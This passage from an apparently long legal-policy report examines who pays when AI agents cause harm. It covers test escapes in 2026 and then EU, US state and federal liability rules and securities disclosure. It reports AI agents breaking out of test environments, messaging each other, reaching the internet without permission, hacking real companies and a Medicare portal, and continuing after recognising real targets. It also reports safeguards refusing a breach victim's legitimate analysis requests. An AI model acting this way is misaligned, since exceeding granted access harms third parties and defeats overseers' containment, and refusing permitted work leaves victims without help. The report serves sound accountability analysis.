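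The warnings that came before the escape are stronger evidence of carelessness than the escape itself, because nobody can patch a flaw they don't know about. In late May an OpenAI team saw agents leaving each other messages and using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call decided the test could continue. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken control of the software, and closed the flaws they knew about. Testing resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

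OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response. Under the Hand formula, the burden of pausing one test for a few weeks looks small, though nobody can complete the calculation without knowing the loss.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July, four days before OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company rebuilt servers, replaced credentials, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement. The safeguards on commercial AI models blocked its requests for help analysing the attack because they could not distinguish a victim's requests from a hacker's, so Hugging Face used an open model on its own computers. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. That left a small part of the work to users, who are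 very unlikely to sue over an hour of their time.

Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to Jacobs's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*. Developers and researchers would have used it to build security tools, so others would have received much of the benefit. OpenAI had not publicly agreed by late July, though its first account of the breach says it gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme (OpenAI, 2026). Delangue has said that his company lacks the time and resources for a legal fight, according to Playtech's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*. A legal fight would be harder still for smaller victims such as RubyGems, a community-run software library. OpenAI's agents had also broken into RubyGems in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini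 also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

OpenAI's investors bore some costs without any lawsuit. The agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI had to rebuild part of its infrastructure and stopped all work on the main model involved. These costs give OpenAI a reason to contain its agents better, but they don't compensate Hugging Face.

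### When the test causes the harm

The breaches by Anthropic's, Google's and Meta's models all happened during tests run by Irregular, a startup with offices in Israel and the United States. The models had to find a hidden piece of information by breaking into a fictional company's computers. The test network should have been offline but was connected to the internet, so the models attacked real companies.

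After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three such incidents, which it describes in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). One model stole credentials from a company that shared its name with the fictional target. Another published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one of them, but stopped when it identified the target as real. By the end of July, Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations. Neither had noticed anything, so without Anthropic's search they might never have known that they had a claim.

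Google said nothing publicly until the Wall Street Journal reported its case in September. Google thought disclosure was unnecessary because its safety checks had worked, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). It notified the three companies, so they could check whether they had been harmed, but other customers of Irregular could not learn from the case.

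The developers and Irregular describe the cause in similar terms but have not said who was responsible for preventing the incidents. Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, and OpenAI, whose model broke into a real website in a similar test, blames a misconfigured environment. Irregular calls the Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta cases "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" but would not tell The Record whether other clients had been affected (*Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

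There is a good case against Irregular, which left the network connected and gave the fictional company a real company's name. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a security expert quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), calls keeping models offline during tests one of the "basic control measures". But the developers had switched off their models' safeguards, and Anthropic told its models they were offline without checking whether this was true. Anthropic accepts that both companies could have tested the connection and watched the logs more closely. It says it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, which is a sensible way to improve safety but does not settle what each company owes.

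Irregular could also blame the models. In all four runs that hit one organisation, Anthropic's model identified the target as real and carried on. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three of its cases. If so, the damage from the same mistake by the verifier depended on how the developer had trained its model. Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from a few uncontrolled incidents, and a court would also struggle to draw them.

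Irregular and its clients do not appear to have published their contracts. The contracts might show who had to check the network, who had to monitor the tests and whether either side had promised to cover the other's losses. They would not bind the companies that the models broke into.

Suppose one of those companies spent $2 million on repairs, a court found Irregular 60% responsible and the developer 40%, and Irregular could pay only $0.5 million. Under proportionate liability, the developer would pay $0.8 million, so the victim would receive $1.3 million and bear the other $0.7 million. Under joint liability, the developer would have to pay that $0.7 million too. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as repair bills, so a victim suing there would need to prove only that the developer was partly at fault.

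One mistake by a verifier can affect several developers at once. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models each broke into a real company that had the same name as a fictional target. Nobody has said whether all three broke into the same company. If they did, a court would have to work out which intrusion caused which costs.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a similar problem in July after deliberately giving models internet access. OpenAI (2026) says AISI told the models which systems were off limits but gave them no rules for using the internet. AISI counted 19 actions outside the test's scope, two of them by an OpenAI model. The Record reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 sent phishing emails to real software developers. AISI detected the activity within three days and contained it about an hour later, whereas some of the Irregular breaches went unnoticed for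 months. If anyone had won damages from AISI, British taxpayers would presumably have paid.

### Three obstacles for victims

Computer-crime laws cover the kind of loss that Hugging Face suffered. The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets victims sue for the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in if that cost is at least $5,000 in a year. California's equivalent also covers the cost of checking whether an intruder altered anything. But these laws apply to people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. OpenAI intended its agents to attack test targets, and nobody there appears to have intended an attack on Hugging Face. Victims also cannot use the federal act to sue over negligent software design.

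A victim could argue that a company is responsible for what its AI agents decide to do, much as an employer is responsible for what its staff do at work. An AI agent is not an employee or a legal person, so a court would have to extend the rule. One could argue that it should, because companies could otherwise avoid liability by leaving decisions to software.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 29 September, arguing that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI says the case has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*).

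LASST, which was not a victim of the breach, is suing for a court order to prevent another one. Its claim is under California's unfair-competition law, which usually requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's Supreme Court accepted that an organisation can meet this requirement if it spent staff time responding to the conduct it is suing over. Hugging Face would not receive any compensation even if LASST won.

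Negligence law does not require intent, but it generally does not compensate purely financial losses, meaning losses that do not result from an injury or damage to the claimant's property. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, holding that local businesses could not sue the gas company in negligence for the income they lost when thousands of residents moved away. The court worried that there would be no clear limit on who could claim.

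Hugging Face paid for investigators and staff time, which are financial losses. It could argue that the agents damaged its servers because it had to rebuild them, but the hardware presumably still worked. Courts have disagreed about whether corrupted data count as damaged property. The court's worry about unlimited claims seems weak when applied to a company whose computers the agents entered, but much stronger when applied to all the users who had to replace their tokens. Some victims may have lost no money. In September, OpenAI admitted that its agents had leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

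Hugging Face may also have a contract claim against OpenAI, which was one of its customers. If Hugging Face's terms forbade break-ins, it could sue for breach without proving intent or physical damage. The companies harmed in Irregular's tests probably had no such contract with Irregular, and may have had none with the developers.

Victims who get past the financial-loss rule still have to show what a reasonably careful company would have done. Norms for safe AI testing are still emerging, as Axios observes. IANS's security advisers say in *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) that OpenAI's account leaves open which standards the industry should adopt. Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing company Gray Swan, told Semafor that existing best practices are probably not enough.

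This uncertainty helps a developer whose agents exploit an unknown flaw more than it helps a verifier that left a network connected. The uncertainty should also shrink with time. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that the first two disclosures made the risk "no longer hypothetical", so a company that suffers a similar breach later will find it harder to call it unforeseeable. Irregular is writing a paper on safe testing, and OpenAI has promised to review its arrangements with outside testers. Courts may treat the resulting practices as the standard of care, although under the tugboat ruling they could demand more.

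### American investigations

On 3 August the attorneys general of 15 states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face breach, earlier intrusions and staff complaints about safeguards. In their letter, they said that OpenAI may have broken consumer-protection and privacy laws (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Without such records, outsiders cannot find out what the company knew before the breach. Later that month Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, which legally requires a response (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

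The 15 attorneys general also asked OpenAI to stop tests that prompt its models to carry out advanced hacking until it could run them safely. Stopping would protect companies like Hugging Face from the tests, but OpenAI would know less about how dangerous its models were. If it released a model without such tests, criminals might discover the model's hacking abilities before OpenAI did.

The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. That inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. None of these investigations had led to a reported penalty by early December.

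### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). OpenAI says the agent did not see personal health records.

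OpenAI apologised for the Medicare hack and promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks (The Queenslander, *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force*, 2026). At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again and said the company should have told the government sooner, even if its information was incomplete. He said OpenAI was checking its agents' activity back to November 2025 and would support a law requiring companies to report breaches.

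Australian taxpayers will pay for the government's investigation of the breach and the rapid review of AI rules it ordered, unless OpenAI reimburses the government. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts released in November show delays within the government.

The cabinet has since accepted all the review's recommendations, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. AI companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour by their models immediately, and a new regulator could test models independently and impose penalties. The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027. Until it passes, companies can choose whether to disclose such breaches. Immediate reporting would let victims limit the damage and preserve evidence, but they would still need a legal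 right to compensation.

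## How laws and bills divide the losses

Unlike Australia's planned rules, a new European Union law that applies from 9 December 2026 gives some victims a right to compensation. American legislators have mostly passed laws that let states fine developers.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The new directive counts software as a product, so European judges will not have to decide whether it is one, as Judge Conway did for Character.AI. Its preamble treats developers of AI systems as manufacturers, according to DataGuidance, a legal research service. The directive exempts free and open-source software that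 people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. The exemption protects a hobbyist, but probably not a company that publishes a model to attract customers to its other services.

Liability is strict, so the injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness, only that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how people could foreseeably use the product and whether it can keep learning after its release. A manufacturer can normally escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. It loses this defence if the defect came from software or an update under its control, or from its failure to supply a safety update.

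Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and lost data, but not for property used only for work or data used for professional purposes. If a worm disabled a computer the dentist used only in her practice, she would have no claim under the directive. She might have one for a laptop she also used at home, but not for the patient records on it.

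Suppose a worm does $1 billion of damage in Europe, and $900 million of it falls on businesses. Even if the victims prove the model was defective, the directive would make the developer pay at most $100 million. The businesses would have to sue under national law, usually for negligence.

The directive would also have been little help after most of the AI agent incidents of 2026. A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service, so a developer could use this defence when an unreleased model breaks out of a test, as in the hypothetical case of the worm that damaged the dentist's computer.

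### Evidence and presumptions

An injured person usually knows little about how a model works. The directive deals with this in two stages. First, if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds. The court has to keep the order proportionate and can protect trade secrets. American plaintiffs already have broad rights to demand documents, but the disclosure rule is a significant change in much of Europe.

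Second, the court presumes some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- It presumes causation if the product was defective and the damage is typical of the defect.
- It presumes a defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that they are likely.

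The company can rebut any of these presumptions, which build on earlier European case law. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling that pacemakers from a group with an unusually high failure rate could count as defective without proof that the patient's own pacemaker was faulty. A model's users all run much the same software, so evidence of frequent failures might help each of them show a defect.

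If a European family's son died after following a chatbot's advice on mixing drugs, the family could ask for the company's safety tests and its records of similar conversations. If the company refused, the court would presume that the chatbot was defective. If it complied but the records were too technical to settle the matter, the family would have to show only that a defect probably existed and probably contributed to the death. Consumer groups think these rules make up for the manufacturer's control of the evidence. Business groups worry that the rules will encourage speculative lawsuits.

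### What the developer can owe in Europe

The directive sets no cap on damages and does not let countries set one. The 1985 version let them cap a manufacturer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, at €70 million or more. A company cannot use its terms of service to avoid liability to an injured person. If several companies are liable, the injured person can claim the whole amount from any of them. A business that substantially modifies someone else's model outside the developer's control, and then sells it, also counts as a manufacturer.

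A criminal's involvement does not reduce the developer's liability if a defect in the model also contributed to the harm. Ball's plan would do nearly the opposite, protecting certified developers from claims over misuse. The victim would still have to show that the model lacked the safety she was entitled to expect, and courts might not expect a model to resist every jailbreak.

A manufacturer escapes liability if obeying the law caused the defect, but not merely because it met a safety standard or passed an audit. A more useful defence for AI developers is that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The European Union judges this objectively, so a developer that skipped a well-known test could not plead its own ignorance. But the defence could shift the loss from an unprecedented failure back to the victims. EU countries may remove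 it for particular types of product if they can justify doing so.

The directive's list of liable businesses covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and a few others, but not verifiers. Women in the position of PIP's patients would therefore still have to rely on national law to sue a certifier. Countries may set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable companies are insolvent, preferably without public money, but the directive does not require them to do so, and it does not require manufacturers to carry insurance. For the invented developer with $50 billion, strict liability would therefore leave the same gap as in the economic model.

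In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people and companies bring negligence claims under national law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and could sometimes have presumed that a company's carelessness caused the system's harmful output. Critics thought the proposal overlapped with the product rules and added to already heavy digital regulation. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters most to businesses such as the dentist's practice, because the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover most of their losses.

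### California's vetoed bill and its replacement

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in 2024, was much tougher than any AI bill it has passed since. It would have required developers of very expensive models to take reasonable care against critical harms, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It would also have required them to have a yearly outside audit.

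Only the state's attorney general could have enforced these safety duties. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing power, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and then $300 million. The attorney general could also have sought damages. If related companies had arranged their corporate structure to avoid liability unreasonably, a court could have made them pay jointly. This rule might have covered some parent companies of the kind that the *Bestfoods* ruling protected. Auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings could have faced fines of up to $10 million in total for related violations.

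Supporters of the bill argued that companies building the most dangerous models should have to take precautions before a disaster. Critics feared that it would discourage developers from publishing their models, because developers could not control how others used them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), he questioned whether the law should depend on a model's cost and computing power or on its actual risks.

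A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. An early version also required an annual audit, but legislators removed that requirement, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

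These penalties are small compared with the cost of serious oversight. If the hypothetical developer broke SB 53 ten times in a year and paid the maximum each time, it would owe $10 million, or 1% of the cost of the extra oversight. It could also reduce the risk of a penalty by promising less in its framework. The law's main effect on liability may come from private lawsuits, in which an injured person could use a broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

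SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk partly by property damage of more than $1 billion, but excludes losses in share value. If a developer's shares lost $20 billion after an incident that harmed nobody, that loss would not count towards the threshold. The law therefore separates investor losses from the public harm it is meant to prevent.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

SB 813 began in 2025 with the kind of bargain Ball had proposed, in which private bodies would certify AI models and certification would be a defence against claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the defence covered deployers and users as well as developers, and that only intentional misconduct would defeat it. In the committee's example, a company notices serious safety problems in certified software but still puts self-driving cars that use it on public roads.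 If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could not recover damages from the developer or the company.

A group of academics and civil-society experts supported the bill because independent experts could update standards faster than a government agency. The committee's analysis warned of the race to the bottom among certifiers that Ball had anticipated. Consumer Attorneys of California objected that courts could already consider good standards when deciding whether a company had been careful, and that victims should not lose their rights if the standards were bad. The bill's sponsor, a group called Fathom, also hoped to become one of the certifiers.

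Some opposition came from the industry that stood to gain from the immunity. TechNet, a technology trade group, wanted California to use established standards bodies and worried that the proposed certifiers would exclude people with industry experience. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms such as "heightened care" were unclear.

Legislators then weakened the protection in stages. By May 2025, certification created only a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could overcome with contrary evidence (California Senate Appropriations Committee, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2025). A person who sues for negligence has to produce evidence of carelessness anyway, so the presumption would have protected developers far less than the original defence. Later amendments removed the presumption too.

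The enacted law keeps none of the early liability protection. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the final text, under which an audit that meets a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from AI. A developer can tell the jury about a favourable audit, and an injured person can point to problems found by an unfavourable one. Courts would probably have allowed both without the law. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself make a company liable under SB 813, though a victim could presumably still use that failure as evidence.

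Newsom signed SB 813 and a companion bill, AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. By 2028 a state agency must set requirements for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs), auditors that the state recognises as experts in assessing AI risks. The framework is voluntary, so developers do not have to hire an IVO (Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*).

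California's AB 316, described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), also stops developers from defending themselves by blaming their AI's autonomy. Sam Nelson's parents are relying on it to stop OpenAI from using that defence for ChatGPT. California therefore ended up with no immunity for audited developers and slightly wider liability for all developers.

### What California's auditors owe

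AB 1405 regulates the auditors. From 2029, they must register with the state before selling or carrying out an audit of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with state law. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must be independent of the company they audit, must not audit their own work and must keep their records for ten years. Each report must explain what the auditor could not examine. Anyone can report misconduct to the state.

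If an auditor breaks these rules, the state can revoke its registration after giving it a chance to correct the problem, and can refer it to the attorney general. Licensed accountants answer to their existing professional board instead. The law does not make auditors liable to victims for damages or require them to hold insurance or a minimum amount of capital. A patient injured after a careless audit would still have to seek damages under the ordinary rules, such as section 324A.

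In a letter opposing AB 1405, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, several trade associations wanted auditors to face legal consequences for misconduct and negligence. They also said that the auditing profession hardly existed yet. It would be hard to address both complaints, because heavy liability could drive away the few organisations that do this work.

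Under SB 813, an IVO may take its fee from the company it assesses, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Neither law requires anyone to assign auditors at random or repeat part of their work. The Gujarat trial suggests that these are gaps. The ten-year rule on records would at least make later checks possible, but the state would have to decide to carry them out.

### Illinois and New York

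Illinois's legislature went further on audits in May 2026, when it passed SB 315. The bill would require large-model developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor would check whether the developer had complied with the law and assess its internal controls. Developers would have to publish a summary of the audit, and the attorney general could see the full report. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill and that Governor JB Pritzker had signalled he would sign it.

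Mandatory audits solve one of Kraakman's problems, since a developer can no longer do without a verifier. But the auditor in SB 315 would not approve each release, so it would have less power than TÜV SÜD had at Brumadinho. It would also check mainly whether a developer had followed its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. A report of repeated violations might still be valuable evidence for victims.

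Another Illinois bill from 2026, SB 3444, would instead have protected developers from liability for catastrophes, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. A developer would have qualified only if it published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, while critics objected that it offered the most protection for the worst accidents.

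If the hypothetical developer had met these conditions, it would have owed nothing for its $400 billion accident, even if it had been negligent. Ball's optional ceiling would instead end immunity once the damage was large enough. SB 3444 did not become law with SB 315, and the audit bill did not adopt SB 3444's exchange of immunity for disclosure.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and resembles SB 53. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 set those limits at $10 million and $30 million and barred the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated the changes before signing.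 Supporters of the final version valued having similar rules in two large states, but the lower fines are even less likely to change a developer's billion-dollar decision.

Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act gives injured people a new right to sue. They can still bring claims under existing law, but proving causation and recovering purely financial losses remain difficult.

### Two opposite bills in Congress

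The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products throughout the United States. Injured people, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue developers over defective designs, missing warnings and broken promises about a product. The bill's definition of harm includes financial and psychological injury, so it might help the consumer defrauded by an AI sales agent in Ramakrishnan's example. A deployer could be liable if it substantially changed the system or deliberately misused it.

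Durbin argues that the threat of lawsuits would make companies consider safety from the start. Opponents fear too many lawsuits over a technology whose outputs are hard to predict. The bill would reduce legal uncertainty, but a family would still have to show that a defect caused a death. It would also do nothing about developers that cannot pay.

The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from liability when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, how it should behave and where it fails, and keep them up to date. The developer could leave out trade secrets unrelated to safety. The protection would not cover recklessness, fraud or deliberate misconduct.

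A patient harmed by AI-assisted treatment would therefore usually have to sue the doctor. Lummis reasons that professionals already have a duty to understand the tools they use, and that disclosure would let them do so. Critics reply that a doctor cannot judge a complex model from its documentation and should not have to pay for the developer's carelessness.

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, deployer liability works well if customers can see how much the developer has invested in reliability. The RISE Act depends on published documents to show them this. If the documents cover only general strengths and known failures, the developer has much less reason to spend money on improvements that customers such as doctors cannot observe.

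### Federal audits and a duty of care

In 2026 Congress began to consider regulation as well as lawsuits. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes a draft of the Great American AI Act by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Large developers would have to hire a federally licensed IVO twice a year to check their compliance and whether their safety plans are adequate. A federal centre would receive the results and refer possible violations to the attorney general. It could also discipline the verifiers, who could lose their licences, like the certifiers in Ball's plan.

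Anthropic published a proposal in June 2026. Evaluators would see the company's most capable models and unredacted risk reports, and would state in a published review whether they disagreed with its conclusions. Anthropic suggested paying them from government money or a shared fund, which would address the main weakness of California's system. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and government power to block unsafe models, which he compared to aircraft regulation. Incumbents can afford such testing more easily than new competitors, so critics have reason to examine who would bear its cost, but the safety argument does not depend on Anthropic's motives.

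In September, Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would require more than disclosure. Citing Reuters, Stan (2026) writes in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that developers of the most advanced models would have a duty to design them with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block some releases, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not published the bill's text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

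A power to block releases, like an injunction, works even against a developer that could not pay for an accident. The effect of the duty of care is harder to predict. If injured people could sue over a breach, the duty might help them prove negligence. If the government alone could enforce the duty, they would gain nothing directly, and they could lose existing claims if the bill also overrode state tort law.

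### Which federal proposals would override tort claims

Federal pre-emption means that federal law overrides state law. This matters especially for liability because tort law comes mainly from the states. A federal statute could override California's SB 53 but leave injured people free to sue under state tort law, or it could override both.

Small differences in a federal statute's wording can decide whether it blocks state tort claims. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a patient sued over a heart catheter that had burst during surgery. Federal law barred states from imposing different "requirements" on federally approved medical devices. The Supreme Court held that these included duties under tort law, so the patient's claims failed. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), by contrast, a federal boating statute barred a conflicting state "law or regulation". The Court let a man sue over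 his wife's death from a boat propeller because that phrase did not cover tort claims and the statute expressly preserved them.

The Senate negotiators' draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan. Without a text, it is unclear whether it would also override tort claims. A bill that let the government approve models and barred other state "requirements" could put developers in much the same position as Medtronic. Victims would then bear the losses if the government approved a dangerous model. A clause preserving tort claims would reduce this risk, though courts can still reject a claim that conflicts with a specific federal rule.

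The other proposals differ more clearly:

- The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give victims stronger protection. It would add a federal claim to the existing state ones.
- The RISE Act would block many state tort claims against developers over professional services, but leave claims against the professionals.
- A ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which the House of Representatives passed in May 2025, would have stopped states from creating special liability rules for AI. It largely spared laws that treat AI like other technology, which would probably have preserved ordinary negligence claims. The Senate removed the ban from the legislation by 99 votes to 1.

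In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but the order cannot itself repeal them. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for crimes that other people commit with their models. Depending on its wording, such a ban could block only regulatory fines or many private claims as well. The recommendation is hard to reconcile with the administration's later preference for using lawsuits to keep AI safe, because most of those lawsuits would depend on state tort law.

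Supporters of pre-emption complain about meeting different rules in each state. TechNet gives this as a reason for opposing SB 813, citing separate audit schemes in Ohio and Connecticut. The argument is strongest for technical standards that conflict. It is weaker for tort law, because makers of cars and medicines already sell across states with different liability rules. Critics of pre-emption add that removing state law before Congress has agreed on a replacement would leave neither regulation nor compensation.

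The table compares the main rules and includes the vetoed SB 1047 to show what California gave up. "Ordinary rules" means the claims tort law already allows.

| Law or bill | Who may sue | What they must prove | What the developer can owe | Protection for complying | What the verifier owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injured people | Defect, damage and causation, with help from presumptions | All covered damage, without a cap | Only if legal requirements caused the defect | Nothing under the directive; national law may differ |
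| California SB 1047, vetoed | Attorney general | A violation that caused harm or an imminent threat, for the largest penalties | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, plus damages | No immunity | Fines of up to $10 million for related violations |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | A violation of the act | Up to $1 million per violation | No immunity | No audit required |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules | Ordinary damages | Courts may consider an audit | Possible loss of status, plus ordinary damages |
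| New York RAISE Act | Attorney general | A violation of the act | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | No immunity | No audit required |
| AI LEAD Act, proposed | Injured people, states and the federal government | A defect, missing warning or broken promise that caused harm | Damages | No immunity | Ordinary rules |
| RISE Act, proposed | Clients harmed through professional services | Usually recklessness or misconduct, if the developer meets the conditions | Nothing for ordinary negligence, if protected | Immunity in return for disclosure | No audit required |

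## What AI companies tell investors, and what happens when investors sue

Laws such as SB 53 are meant to protect the public, so investors have to rely on securities law. That law lets a company take almost any lawful risk with investors' money as long as it discloses the important risks. The company does not have to say how likely a catastrophe is or how much it would cost.

### What companies have to disclose

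Before a company sells shares to the American public, it files a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called the S-1. Once its shares are trading, it has to update much of the same information every year and every quarter. Four requirements matter most for AI safety:

- The company must describe the risk factors that make its shares a risky investment.
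- It must describe important lawsuits against it, including any it knows a government is preparing. It can usually leave out a damages claim worth less than 10% of its current assets.
- Managers must discuss trends and uncertainties they know about that are reasonably likely to have an important effect on the company's finances.
- The company must account for loss contingencies, which are possible losses from something that has already happened.

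ASC 450, the accounting standard for loss contingencies, sorts possible losses by how likely they are. If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate it, the company records it as a cost. If a loss is only reasonably possible, the company describes it in the notes to its accounts and either estimates the amount or says it can't. The company can generally ignore a remote loss. The standard gives no percentages, but accountants often take "probable" to mean a chance of at least 70% or 80%.

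When a company gives no figure for a lawsuit, it can mean that a loss is unlikely or that nobody knows how large it will be. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Book Settlement Leaves A Wider Copyright Fight Ahead* reports that by June 2026 Anthropic had paid $300 million of a copyright settlement with authors and recorded the other $1.2 billion as a liability. The company gives no total for its unresolved disputes with music publishers, news publishers and other authors.

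### Why a catastrophe never becomes a number

The hypothetical developer has a 2% chance each year of an accident that would cost it all of its $50 billion. Suppose it is also defending a lawsuit that it has an 80% chance of losing, and that losing would cost it $100 million.

| | Pending lawsuit | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the loss | 80% | 2% a year |
| Cost to the company | $100 million | $50 billion |
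| Expected cost | $80 million | $1 billion |
| Amount in the accounts | $100 million | $0 |

A company would not list the catastrophe among its lawsuits, because nobody has been hurt yet. At 2% a year, it is probably not "reasonably likely", so managers can leave it out of their discussion of trends. Nor is it a loss contingency under American accounting rules, because a company that might injure people in future does not have a liability yet, even if it has no insurance. A risk of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years, but each year's accounts would still omit it.

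The company must mention the danger among its risk factors. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size, and a 2% chance of losing everything would surely matter to a shareholder. But the company can describe the danger without giving any figures.

A developer would record a figure for its liability only after the accident, and even then the figure might be far too low. If a company can estimate only a range, and no figure within it is more likely than the others, it records the lowest. A developer whose lawyers expected it to pay between $5 billion and $50 billion would record $5 billion.

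There is a good reason to keep guesses out of the accounts. If they were allowed, managers could set aside money for imaginary disasters in good years and release it in bad ones to make profits look steady. A company could still publish an estimate outside its accounts. The Federal Reserve does something similar for large American banks when it publishes how much each would lose in a hypothetical recession.

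### Anthropic's filing

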